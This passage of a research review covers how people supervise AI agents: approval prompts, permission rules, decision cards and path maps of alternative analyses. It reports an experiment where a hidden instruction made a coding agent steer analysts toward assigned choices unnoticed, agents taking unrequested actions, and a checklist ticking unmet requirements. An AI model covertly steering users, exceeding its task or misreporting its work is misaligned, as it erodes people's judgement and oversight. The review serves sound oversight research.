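| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

The consequence display more than halved unsafe approvals compared with the conventional prompt. People became more suspicious in general, as the extra refusals show, but they also got better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones. They took twice as long and put in considerably more effort.

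Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all, since the log alone accounts for 22.5 of the 30.8 points between the first display and the last. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the consequence display reduced unsafe approvals by a further 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The consequence display may well be better than the log, but this experiment can't establish that. When the violation depended on a link across several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of these two displays. A single sentence may be too short to explain such a link.

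Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, which is probably far more than in real use. If one in 100 were unsafe and people behaved as they did in the experiment, the consequence display would stop about three more unsafe actions per 1,000 requests than the conventional prompt. Users would also refuse about 58 more harmless requests and spend nearly five more hours deciding. That could be worthwhile for medical records but not for calendar invitations. The benefit would probably shrink further as people became less vigilant.

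The statements in the experiment were always accurate. In a separate test, the program that Hossain and colleagues built to find such consequences detected 107 of 120 violations. Nobody has yet tested what users do when the statement leaves out the crucial fact, but the green ticks in the Magentic-UI study are a reason for concern.

### Fewer requests

Another response to tiring prompts is to show fewer of them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of handling permissions with 113 people who had no software background. Each person supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages.

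One group was asked to approve every action. In the second, a language model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user. The third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. The wording of the requests was the same in all three groups.

| | Approved every action | Model chose what to ask | Set own rules |
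|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Unrequested actions approved when the agent asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Average number of requests | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who set their own rules blocked the smallest share of actions. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Selection explains part of that approval rate, because anyone who had chosen "never" did not see those requests. But it can't explain why the group blocked a smaller share overall, since that share includes automatic refusals. Setting rules may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, although Yan did not test this. Assignment to the groups was also not fully random, because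 later recruits all went into the group that set rules.

Cutting the number of requests from 18 to 10 did not make people noticeably stricter about the remaining ones. But a session of a few minutes is too short to produce much fatigue, so the benefit of fewer requests might appear only after weeks of use.

In every group, at least 84% of the people the agent asked let it call the airport to confirm the flight. These approvals weren't necessarily mistakes, since many users would be glad of the help. Yan measured whether people kept the agent to its task, while Hossain and colleagues measured whether they enforced a restriction. A user can reasonably enforce a restriction and still let the agent go beyond its task.

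Permission requests also cover only the actions designers think are worth asking about. Magentic-UI asks for approval before actions the user can't undo, such as a payment. Ticking a residency box is easy to undo, so the agent would have ticked it without asking. It would have asked the teacher only to approve a purchase that looked right.

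## Showing the choices an agent made unasked

The teacher didn't mention residency, but any ticket price the agent reported would depend on an assumption about it, even if the agent ignored the residency box.

Instructions for long tasks leave many choices open. Anthropic used a classifier to list the decisions in about 400,000 coding sessions and identify who made each one. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. The agent made the rest. Most of these choices don't matter to users, who probably wouldn't want to hear about all of them.

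Statisticians call the range of possible choices in a data analysis a garden of forking paths. An analysis with four decisions and two reasonable options for each has 16 possible versions. An action trace records only the version that the agent carried out. Even if the trace is complete and accurate, the reader has to notice that a step was a choice, think of the alternative and work out what it would have changed. Magentic-UI's list of assumptions helps users notice the choices, but they still have to think of the alternatives and work out their effects.

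### Analysts who followed a coin flip

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026), Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what causes what. Each used Anthropic's Claude Code to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advisory service for its members, and had to recommend either extending the service to every farm or ending it.

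Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the five decisions that each analyst faced:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Compare levels of productivity, with adjustments | Compare changes over time |
| Farms covered | All members | Only farms enrolled in the service |
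| Weighting | Count every farm equally | Count farms by how much they produce |
| Recommendation | Extend the service | End it |

For each decision, a coin flip that the analysts didn't know about determined which option the agent would favour. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, explains that a hidden instruction told the agent to argue for its assigned side but stay honest, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

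On the first four decisions, the analysts chose the agent's side 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a much smaller effect of 17 percentage points, which was not significant (p = 0.069). But in an exploratory analysis, its leans on the first four decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The agent seems to have influenced the conclusion mainly through the earlier technical choices, so an analyst who questioned only its final advice could have missed most of its influence.

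Afterwards, the analysts correctly recalled most of their choices, and over half felt that the recommendation was more their own work than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. People's own reports are therefore a poor measure of how much an agent influenced them.

Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake in the usual sense, and overreliance can't be calculated. The analysts may have found the arguments convincing or simply gone along with them. Ignoring the agent would not have been a good solution either. According to a Chinese report, 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time was also shorter with AI, at 65 minutes instead of 90.

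The trial covered only one task, and the researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 people had started. They also told the agent to argue for a side, which an ordinary agent might do less persistently. But they chose that side at random, whereas an ordinary agent's preferences wouldn't be random. If many teams used the same model and it favoured the same method each time, their agreement could look like independent confirmation.

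The agent argued for its choices openly, so the analysts could see that there was a decision to make, and most still sided with the agent. An interface that flags a choice but gives only the agent's argument for it may therefore change very little.

According to 凤凰网, the researchers suggest that the agent could either present the best case for both sides or ask for the user's view before giving its own. The trial tested neither remedy, and one result casts some doubt on asking first. Analysts who had already taken a side were 53 points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed. Turner suggests a standing instruction for the agent to state its choices and explain why the analyst might choose differently. This would take very little effort to try, but it depends on the agent recognising its own choices.

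### Decision cards during the run

While an agent is still working, another program can look for the choices the agent made unasked. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who use agents every day. Ten said they often watched the agent to catch errors or wrong assumptions, but most descriptions of the traces resembled one participant's complaint, "I don't know what it's doing."

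The researchers built Sidecar, a browser extension that adds a second chat beside the agent's. It works as follows:

1. Sidecar detects from the browser's network traffic that the user has sent a prompt and is waiting.
2. It gathers the conversation, the agent's live reasoning text and the work so far. For an app, it pieces the code together from the incoming data. For a video, it samples frames.
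3. Once it has enough evidence, a small, fast language model looks for choices that the agent has made and the prompt didn't specify. Each becomes a decision card.
4. The card links to its evidence, such as a few lines of code. Longer waits produce more cards, and Sidecar removes those that have gone out of date.

Suppose a user asks for an app to organise potluck dinners. The agent has to decide how many dishes to plan for, so it makes up a formula based on the number of guests. Sidecar lists this choice under "Decisions worth reviewing", and clicking it opens the code. Sidecar also makes "explore" cards, which suggest directions for the task, such as tracking allergies. The user can discuss any of this in the side chat without affecting the agent's work, then send the agent an instruction when it finishes.

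Pu and colleagues tested Sidecar with 16 people at a large technology company. Half made short videos and half built web apps. Everyone did one task with Sidecar and a similar one without it, for about 15 minutes each, then rated both on seven-point scales.

| Median rating (1–7) | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| My attention drifted away from the task | 6.0 | 3.0 | 0.018 |
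| I considered alternatives I would not have thought of | 4.0 | 6.0 | 0.021 |
| I felt involved in what the AI was doing | 3.5 | 5.0 | 0.005 |
| Mental demand | 2.5 | 5.0 | 0.003 |
| I understood what the AI was doing | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.268 |
| I noticed choices I had not asked for | 5.0 | 6.0 | 0.242 |

The first four differences remained significant after a correction for the number of questions. The browser logs support the finding on attention. People spent 13% of their waiting time on other tabs when they had Sidecar and 35% when they didn't, although the waits were about equally long.

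The last row comes closest to testing the decision cards, and it shows no clear improvement. It may be a poor measure, since people can't count the choices they failed to notice. Participants already gave themselves 5 out of 7 without Sidecar. The interviews were more encouraging. Six participants described finding an unwanted decision while the agent was still working. One saw what kind of game the agent was building, realised they wanted a different one and stepped in. Without Sidecar, the same person hadn't understood what the agent was doing until the finished interface appeared.

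Mental demand rose partly because participants had to think harder about their task, which they welcomed, and partly because they had to interpret each suggestion and relate it to the agent's work. Some suggestions covered choices that didn't matter to the user. A designer with no coding background saw decisions about an algorithm, which they had been happy to leave to the agent, but wanted to know where it had got the font and the spacing. A program that extracts choices therefore also needs a way to identify the ones its user cares about.

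The experiment can't separate the effects of the cards from those of the side chat. Of the 28 pieces of text that participants moved from Sidecar to the main agent's message box, half came from a suggestion and half were text they had written themselves, so the chat may have mattered as much as the cards. Five people said their interest was partly due to novelty. Pu and colleagues didn't measure how many important choices the cards missed, or whether the finished apps and videos suited their users better.

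### Showing where the other choices lead

A decision card tells the user that the agent chose a formula, but not what would have happened with another one. An Agentic Path Map shows the alternatives with their results after the run has finished. For the farming cooperative, a small map might look like this, with made-up results:

| | Analysis 1 | Analysis 2 | Analysis 3 | Analysis 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
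| **Estimated gain in productivity** | 1.0% | 1.8% | 5.2% | 6.0% |
| Yield per unit of operating cost | ● | ● | | |
| Yield per hectare | | | ● | ● |
| Compare changes over time | ● | | ● | |
| Compare levels | | ● | | ● |

If the board wants a gain of at least 3%, the recommendation depends only on how the analyst measures productivity. The method of comparison changes the estimate by less than a point. An action trace would contain only one of these columns, so an analyst reading it couldn't tell which of the two choices deserved attention.

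Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested maps of this kind with 48 novice analysts, who knew some statistics but not enough to build such a map themselves. The two questions were whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs and whether larger groups of capuchin monkeys are more likely to win fights. For each question, the researchers had an AI agent carry out nine defensible analyses from a collection that experts had made. The results ranged from negative to positive.

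Each participant saw a single analysis for one question and several for the other. The single analysis always had the highest or lowest result. Half the participants saw three analyses on their map (the lowest, middle and highest results) and half saw all nine. Before and after looking at the results, participants marked the answer they thought most likely and set a range of plausible alternatives. They couldn't see the results while giving their final answer.

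### Weight of Advice

To measure how far an extreme result had pulled people towards it, the researchers used Weight of Advice:

Weight of Advice = (final − initial) ÷ (shown − initial)

Suppose an analyst expects the advisory service to raise productivity by 2%, sees one analysis that puts the gain at 6%, and revises the estimate to 5%. The weight on that result is (5 − 2) ÷ (6 − 2) = 0.75. If the same analyst had instead seen a map of several analyses and revised the estimate only to 3%, the weight on the 6% result would be 0.25. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the result, and 1 means they adopted it completely. For maps, the calculation used the most extreme result in the direction the person moved as the value shown.

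The measure becomes unstable when the initial estimate is close to the result. Someone who starts at 5.9%, sees a result of 6% and ends at 5.5% has a weight of −4, although they barely changed their mind. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues removed values below −0.5 or above 1.5, a step that was not in their registered plan.

The table compares several analyses with one. The last column gives the estimated probability that the effect is in the direction the researchers predicted, so 50% would mean no evidence either way.

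| Measure | Change | Effect size (standard deviations) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on an extreme result | −0.28 | −0.63 | 99.9% |
| Distance from the middle result | Closer | −0.38 | 96% |
| Width of the plausible range | +2% of the scale | 0.09 | 74% |
| Time spent looking at the results | +138 seconds | 0.96 | Over 99.9% |
| Load from the difficulty of the task (1–9) | +0.67 | 0.40 | 99% |
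| Load from the way it was presented (1–9) | +0.41 | 0.31 | 95% |
| Productive mental effort (1–9) | +0.18 | 0.17 | 82% |

People gave much less weight to extreme results when they could also see other results. They also spent over two minutes longer on the results and found both the task and the display more demanding. There is weaker evidence that they put more useful effort into learning.

Part of the main effect comes from the choice of comparison. People who see a single analysis have good reason to move towards its result, and in this experiment that analysis was always the most extreme of the nine. An agent that happened to choose the middle analysis would have misled people far less, so the experiment probably overstates how much a map adds on an average run. It does show how far one valid result can mislead a reasonable person.

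The map made people's best guesses less extreme but didn't clearly improve their sense of how much they didn't know. Their plausible ranges hardly widened, which is more surprising, because nine defensible analyses that disagree even about the direction of an effect should make people less sure of the answer. Seven people said they had become more uncertain, but five said they had settled on the middle result and four said they had looked for the one correct analysis, which may explain why the ranges changed so little. One of those four had also picked the analysis that best matched their own beliefs.

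Few people would have found the alternatives on their own. When the researchers asked what they would try next, only six of the 48 named a different model or a variable to adjust for. Ten more said in general terms that they would change the model or the variables they adjusted for. One of those ten wanted to try "different analysis approaches" but wasn't sure what those would be.

### Three paths or nine

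Showing people nine analyses had little more effect than showing them three. Those who saw nine gave slightly less weight to the extremes (an effect of −0.20), ended slightly closer to the middle result (−0.24), found the task slightly harder (0.22) and reported a little less productive effort (−0.14). With 24 people in each group, all of these estimates are very uncertain. The interval for the first runs from −0.74 to 0.34, so showing nine analyses rather than three could considerably reduce the weight people give to the extremes or somewhat increase it.

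Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues see a sample of three as a promising compromise. It would save the reader effort but not necessarily reduce computation, because their three were the lowest, middle and highest results, and a program can't identify those until it has run all nine analyses. They didn't measure the resources needed to run the extra analyses.

### Who supplies the alternatives

The maps in the experiment were also better than an agent could reliably produce, because experts chose the alternatives and the researchers checked the agent's code by hand. An agent that draws its own map might leave out the choice that matters most. If the agent overlooked the possibility that some pupils live outside the state, its map of the school trip would compare weekday and weekend prices and look complete. The agent might also include analyses that no expert would defend, or several near-copies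 of one analysis. Near-copies would shift the middle result, which some participants treated as the answer.

The three experiments were also small and drew participants from narrow groups: 50 specialists, 16 employees of a technology company, and 48 people recruited mostly through one university. Some of the 48 found the task confusing and gave implausible estimates. Nobody has tested a path map on an agent that books travel or fills in forms, though the idea is easiest to explain with such an agent.

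### Asking first or showing afterwards

An agent could avoid much of this by asking the user before it chooses. For the school trip, "Do all the pupils live in the state?" takes a few seconds to answer, while the path maps took people more than two minutes. The number of questions also grows more slowly than the number of runs needed for a map. Four decisions with two options each need at most four questions, but a complete map needs 16 runs.

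Asking works less well when the user can't answer. Many people could say where their pupils live but not whether to compare farms by levels or by changes over time, or whether that choice matters. A map can show them that it doesn't. The agent may also discover a choice only halfway through the task, when the user is busy with something else, and then it has to wait or guess. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues accept that questions suit people who don't mind interruptions, but argue that asking about every choice in a complex task would burden users too much. An agent could instead learn the user's preferences from past behaviour and ask less often, but it would still lack some of the context. For example, the teacher's earlier requests might not have revealed where this year's pupils live.

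When people see the results first, they can choose the path whose result they like, a concern two participants raised about the maps. Researchers may do the same by trying many methods and reporting the one that gives the answer they wanted, so a scientist should usually settle the method before seeing the results. A teacher buying tickets can reasonably see the prices first, because they can use the price difference to decide whether residency is worth checking.

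The two approaches can also be combined. The agent could look up both the resident and the non-resident total, which doesn't commit the school to anything, and ask one question before it pays. No experiment has yet compared asking, showing and a mixture of the two on the same task, so it is unknown how much time each would save or how many errors each would prevent.

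## When the effects hold across scenarios and users

Very few experiments have measured whether an explanation interface makes people's judgement more consistent across scenarios. Measuring this requires people to judge many scenarios with and without the explanation, but most studies use one or a few tasks. *Do Expressions Change Decisions?* (2025), which tested the tone of AI explanations, notes that earlier work on how explanations are expressed mostly covered specific scenarios.

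The limited evidence from experiments on agents suggests that these interfaces help judgement in some scenarios and harm it in others, rather than making it steadier. Reward bars helped people predict what the game-playing agent would do about enemy tanks, but extra information seemed to hurt their predictions of other decisions. RoboLeader's reasons reduced complacency in one experiment but not in the next, and activation displays helped more with a role-playing chatbot than with an ordinary assistant.

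The closest direct evidence is about trust in a medical classifier, not an agent. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) had 418 people in the UK assess an AI's verdicts on images of skin lesions. Everyone saw the same display, with the AI's melanoma score, a reliability score and a saliency map. The researchers varied the introduction to the system in five ways and assigned each person one of five sets of 15 cases. They then compared people's ratings with how well the AI performed on the cases each person saw.

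The set of cases explained substantially more of the variation in calibration than the introduction did, partly because of arithmetic. If people always gave the AI 60 out of 100, their ratings would look well calibrated on a set where it was right 60% of the time and badly calibrated on a set where it was right 80% of the time. Calibration also didn't improve over the 15 cases, so people didn't adjust much to what they saw. Every participant had the display, so the study can't show whether it helped more with some cases than with others.

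### What an average effect can hide

Results differ widely across much larger collections of experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments, most of which asked people to make a decision with an AI's advice. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, in standard deviations) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Whether the AI explained its advice made no significant difference.

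Explanations may still have an effect, since gains in some tasks may have cancelled out losses in others. The results varied a great deal, and Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that about 98% of the variation in their main comparison reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. They suspect that the effect of an explanation depends on factors such as the type of AI, but they had too few studies to test this.

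Relative ability did matter. When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than leaving the AI alone (g = −0.54). One team had used the same interface, and an AI that was 73% accurate, on several tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
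| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

The same researchers have since built a meta-analysis that AI agents update automatically. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. The overall pattern was the same, with people and AI together doing better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35). This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone (p = 0.002).

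This is a reason to take explanations more seriously, but not strong evidence that they improve judgement. The analysis was exploratory, made many comparisons without correcting for their number, and compared different experiments. It also can't distinguish good judgement from copying the AI. If an AI is more accurate than its user, an explanation that persuades the user to accept every answer will raise the user's score.

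### The same support on different tasks

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested similar kinds of support on two different tasks. In one, students chose the missing panel in a grid of shapes, and in the other they answered logic questions from the LSAT. The AI was right on six of the ten questions in each task, and each group of 20 students saw the AI's answers with a different kind of support.

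The table counts an AI error as corrected only if the student both rejected the AI's answer and chose the right one. The accuracy figure for explanations on the visual puzzles is calculated from the other two columns.

| | Right AI answers accepted | AI errors corrected | Students' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Visual puzzles** | | | |
| With the AI's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| With the AI's probability for each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
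| **Logic questions** | | | |
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With the AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| With an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With the AI's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the visual puzzles, students who read fluent explanations corrected 13 of 80 AI errors, while students who saw probabilities corrected 30 of 80. The difference across the four kinds of AI support narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055), and accuracy did not differ significantly either. The explanations and probabilities came from different models, so the two groups probably faced different mistakes.

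In a separate study, 27 students worked on such puzzles and received the AI's help one step at a time. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when they saw the AI's answer, and was 49% after they then saw an explanation or a heatmap. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation or heatmap.

On the logic questions, students who read the AI's explanations were significantly more accurate than every other group and did better than the AI alone, which scored 60%. They still failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors. It is less certain that the explanations significantly improved error correction, because the paper prints identical test statistics for correction and accuracy.

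Cohen and colleagues offer several reasons for the contrast. Written explanations suit written arguments, but readers have to translate a description of shapes back into a picture. The AI's probabilities also differed in quality. On the visual puzzles it often spread them across several options, but on the logic questions it often gave wrong answers very high probabilities. The two tasks differed in so many ways that the experiments can't show which reason matters most.

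The effects can differ even between studies that use the same type of task. Fernandes and colleagues also used LSAT-style problems, and found that summaries of a model's reasoning did not change scores and full traces lowered them. Their participants did better than the model when they saw only its answers. Cohen and colleagues' answer-only group did worse than the model, so an explanation had more room to help.

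### Whether the user can check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. Suppose an AI says that a maze has a route to the exit and draws the route. Finding a route from scratch may take a long search, but anyone can quickly follow the drawn line and see whether it crosses a wall.

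Suppose an AI calls a film review positive and highlights the phrases that led it to this verdict. The phrases may well be positive, and the highlighting may faithfully show what the AI relied on. But the reviewer might go on to say the film was terrible. To find out, the user has to read the whole review, which is the task the AI was supposed to help with.

Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. In five, they judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, and in all five, people and AI together did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, showing the AI's answer and confidence without an explanation had the same effect.

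This pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the results were published. This matters for the logic questions, because they classified written rationales for such questions as not allowing verification. Yet Cohen and colleagues' AI-written rationales raised accuracy by 24 points, compared with 7 for experts' rationales taken from the same earlier study that Fok and Weld had classified. Perhaps the newer rationales made the logic easier to check. To test the theory properly, researchers would need to measure how easily people can check an explanation before finding out whether it helps.

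Verification can also be one-sided. If the drawn route crosses a wall, the user knows that this route fails, but not whether the maze has an exit. An explanation may also leave out the comparison the user needs. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a route to one exit doesn't answer it, because the user can't see how long the routes to the other two are. Fok and Weld predict that showing the shortest route to each exit would help. They didn't test this, but it is a good argument for showing alternatives, as path maps do.

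Fok and Weld consider verifiability more important than faithfulness for a single decision. A person may solve a problem by intuition and then write a proof that doesn't describe how they found the answer but still lets a reader check it. Faithfulness matters more when users want to predict what an agent will do next time.

Verification also requires knowledge of the task. For the school trip, a screenshot of the aquarium's price list would let anyone confirm the resident price, but not that the pupils were residents. The teacher could check the line "Assumes that all 50 pupils live in the state" in seconds, even though it contains no evidence, but a colleague who had never met the class could not.

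### Whether checking is worth the effort

People may not check an answer even when they can. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. In a simple version of this account, a person checks an answer if:

[e·h − (1 − e)·f]·B > C

Here e is the chance that the AI is wrong, h is the chance that checking turns a wrong answer into a right one, and f is the chance that checking turns a right answer into a wrong one. B is the value of being right, and C is the time and effort that checking takes. An explanation that is easy to verify raises h and lowers C.

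In the researchers' experiments, people had to find which of four exits a maze led to. They had help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time, so e is 0.2. If h is 0.9 and f is 0.05, the term in brackets is 0.2 × 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.14.

One experiment paid a bonus of either 50 cents or 1 cent for each correct maze. With the larger bonus, checking is worth 7 cents on average. The studies usually paid $4 for 20 minutes, or 20 cents a minute, so 7 cents pays for 21 seconds of work. That makes it worthwhile to spend ten seconds following a highlighted route, but not a minute on written directions. With the 1-cent bonus, checking is worth less than half a second of work.

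The results broadly fit this account:

- **Difficulty of the task:** highlighting the AI's route reduced overreliance in large mazes (50 × 50 squares), but not noticeably in small ones (10 × 10), which people could easily solve themselves.
- **Effort of reading the explanation:** people accepted more wrong answers when the AI described its route in words ("left, up, right") than when it highlighted the route. The written version seemed no better than no explanation.
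- **Obviousness of the error:** in one version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this accepted a single wrong answer.
- **Reward:** people accepted fewer wrong answers when the bonus was 50 cents.

People who saw the blue line received no bonus for correct answers and still rejected every wrong one, so they weren't simply calculating their pay. The account is also hard to apply in advance. Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted that highlighting would help in medium-sized mazes too, and found no clear sign that it did. They suggest that these mazes weren't hard enough, but the theory didn't include a difficulty threshold.

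The mazes also made checking unusually reliable, because the AI's mistakes were always visible as routes that went through walls. But the checklist for Magentic-UI sometimes showed a green tick beside a requirement the agent hadn't met. A user who trusts that tick has a low h, even if the checklist is easy to read.

The inequality also shows that checking is less useful when the agent is more accurate. If the AI were wrong only 5% of the time and the other figures stayed the same, the term in brackets would be 0.045 − 0.0475, which is slightly negative. Checking would then make people's answers worse even if it took no time, because they would change more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. This assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. Before a large payment that the user can't reverse, wrongly stopping the agent may do much less harm than wrongly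 letting it continue.

### What the user already knows

Experts should be able to check more of an agent's work, and faster. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* with 20 professionals at a large technology company. They classified eight as experts and 12 as novices based on the participants' self-rated experience and confidence in data science.

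All participants had 30 minutes to use GitHub Copilot as a coding agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. As stated in the instructions, the data didn't record who had left, so participants had to invent a stand-in for leaving.

Without intervention, the agent tended to build a circular model. For example, it might label people as likely to leave if their meeting hours had fallen, then use meeting hours to predict that label. Such a model's reported accuracy is 90% or more, but it has learned nothing about who leaves.

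| | Experts (8) | Novices (12) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for understanding their own work | 51% | 22% |
| Average validity of the work | 59% | 50% |
| Produced a full working analysis with example results | 2 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
| Built a circular model, out of those who built a model | 4 of 6 | 7 of 9 |

Experts understood more than novices but finished less, because they more often spent time breaking the task into parts, exploring the data and questioning the agent's choices. Two novice designers produced complete notebooks but scored zero for understanding.

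None of the 11 people with a circular model, including four experts, noticed the problem. They could have found it by comparing the formula for the label with the list of predictors. The account based on the effort of checking may explain why nobody did, since they had little time and the high accuracy gave them no obvious reason to look. Only two other participants, both expert data scientists, noticed or deliberately avoided the circularity.

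Expertise also didn't help people who hardly looked at the work. Three of the eight experts scored zero for understanding. One of them had handed the task to several subagents, ignored their reasoning and run out of time before reviewing the result. Across all participants, those who stayed more involved understood more (r = 0.73) but completed less (r = −0.59).

A later exercise without AI suggested that people tend to miss errors they can find only by comparing a text with its numbers. Ma and colleagues gave participants a flawed analysis to review, and 70% noticed that it left out everyone who didn't use the product under study, which the text stated. Nobody noticed that its conclusions ignored correlations of almost zero. An interface could put each claim next to its evidence, but Magentic-UI's linked checklist did roughly this and didn't help people catch more errors.

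The study is small, and Ma and colleagues present its findings as hypotheses. The experts' understanding varied so much that the average describes few of them well. The time limit may have created much of the trade-off between understanding and finishing. Above all, everyone used the same interface, so the study can't show whether explanations help experts more than novices.

### Who should set the level of detail

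Experts and novices also want different explanations. In *From Tool to Agent* (2026), expert workers wanted brief signals that could quickly support or challenge their own judgement, while less experienced workers wanted fuller reasoning they could learn from. *A Framework of User Experience Principles for Human-AI Agent Interaction* (2026) reports that transparency seemed to matter more to novices, as a basis for trust, while experienced users put speed first.

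Other studies fit this division less well. *How Does Users' App Knowledge Influence the Preferred Level of Detail* (2025), a survey of 58 people about ordinary software, found no relationship between how well they knew an app and how much detail they wanted. The setting may also matter. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025), people generally preferred complete explanations and favoured selective ones mainly in less professional contexts.

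An interface could let users choose how much explanation they see, so that designers don't have to guess. The closest evidence from professionals comes from *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), in which sleep specialists marked brief awakenings in recordings with the help of an AI. Of the eight specialists, six said they preferred a medium level of explanation, two preferred a detailed one and none wanted a brief one. This doesn't fit well with the idea that experts want only short signals. However, it is only a stated preference, and no experiment seems to have let professionals set the level as they worked and then measured whether they caught more errors.

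A system could instead choose when to show an explanation. *Less or More* (2025) tested this with structured explanations of AI recommendations on very small devices. People were less satisfied with this approach than when the system always showed an explanation.

Letting people ask for more information has the same weakness as starting a review from the final answer, because they may ask only when something looks wrong. Penn State describes a study in which participants could request more information about a system that had promised them five top picks. They trusted the system without an explanation when it delivered five, but needed a detailed one when it delivered fewer.

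Users may also misjudge how closely they will supervise an agent. Seven of the 12 novices in Ma and colleagues' study were less involved than they had said they would be, and none were more involved. They had been describing their usual work, not this unfamiliar task, which may explain some of the gap. But a user who picks the brief display and plans to open the details later may never open them.
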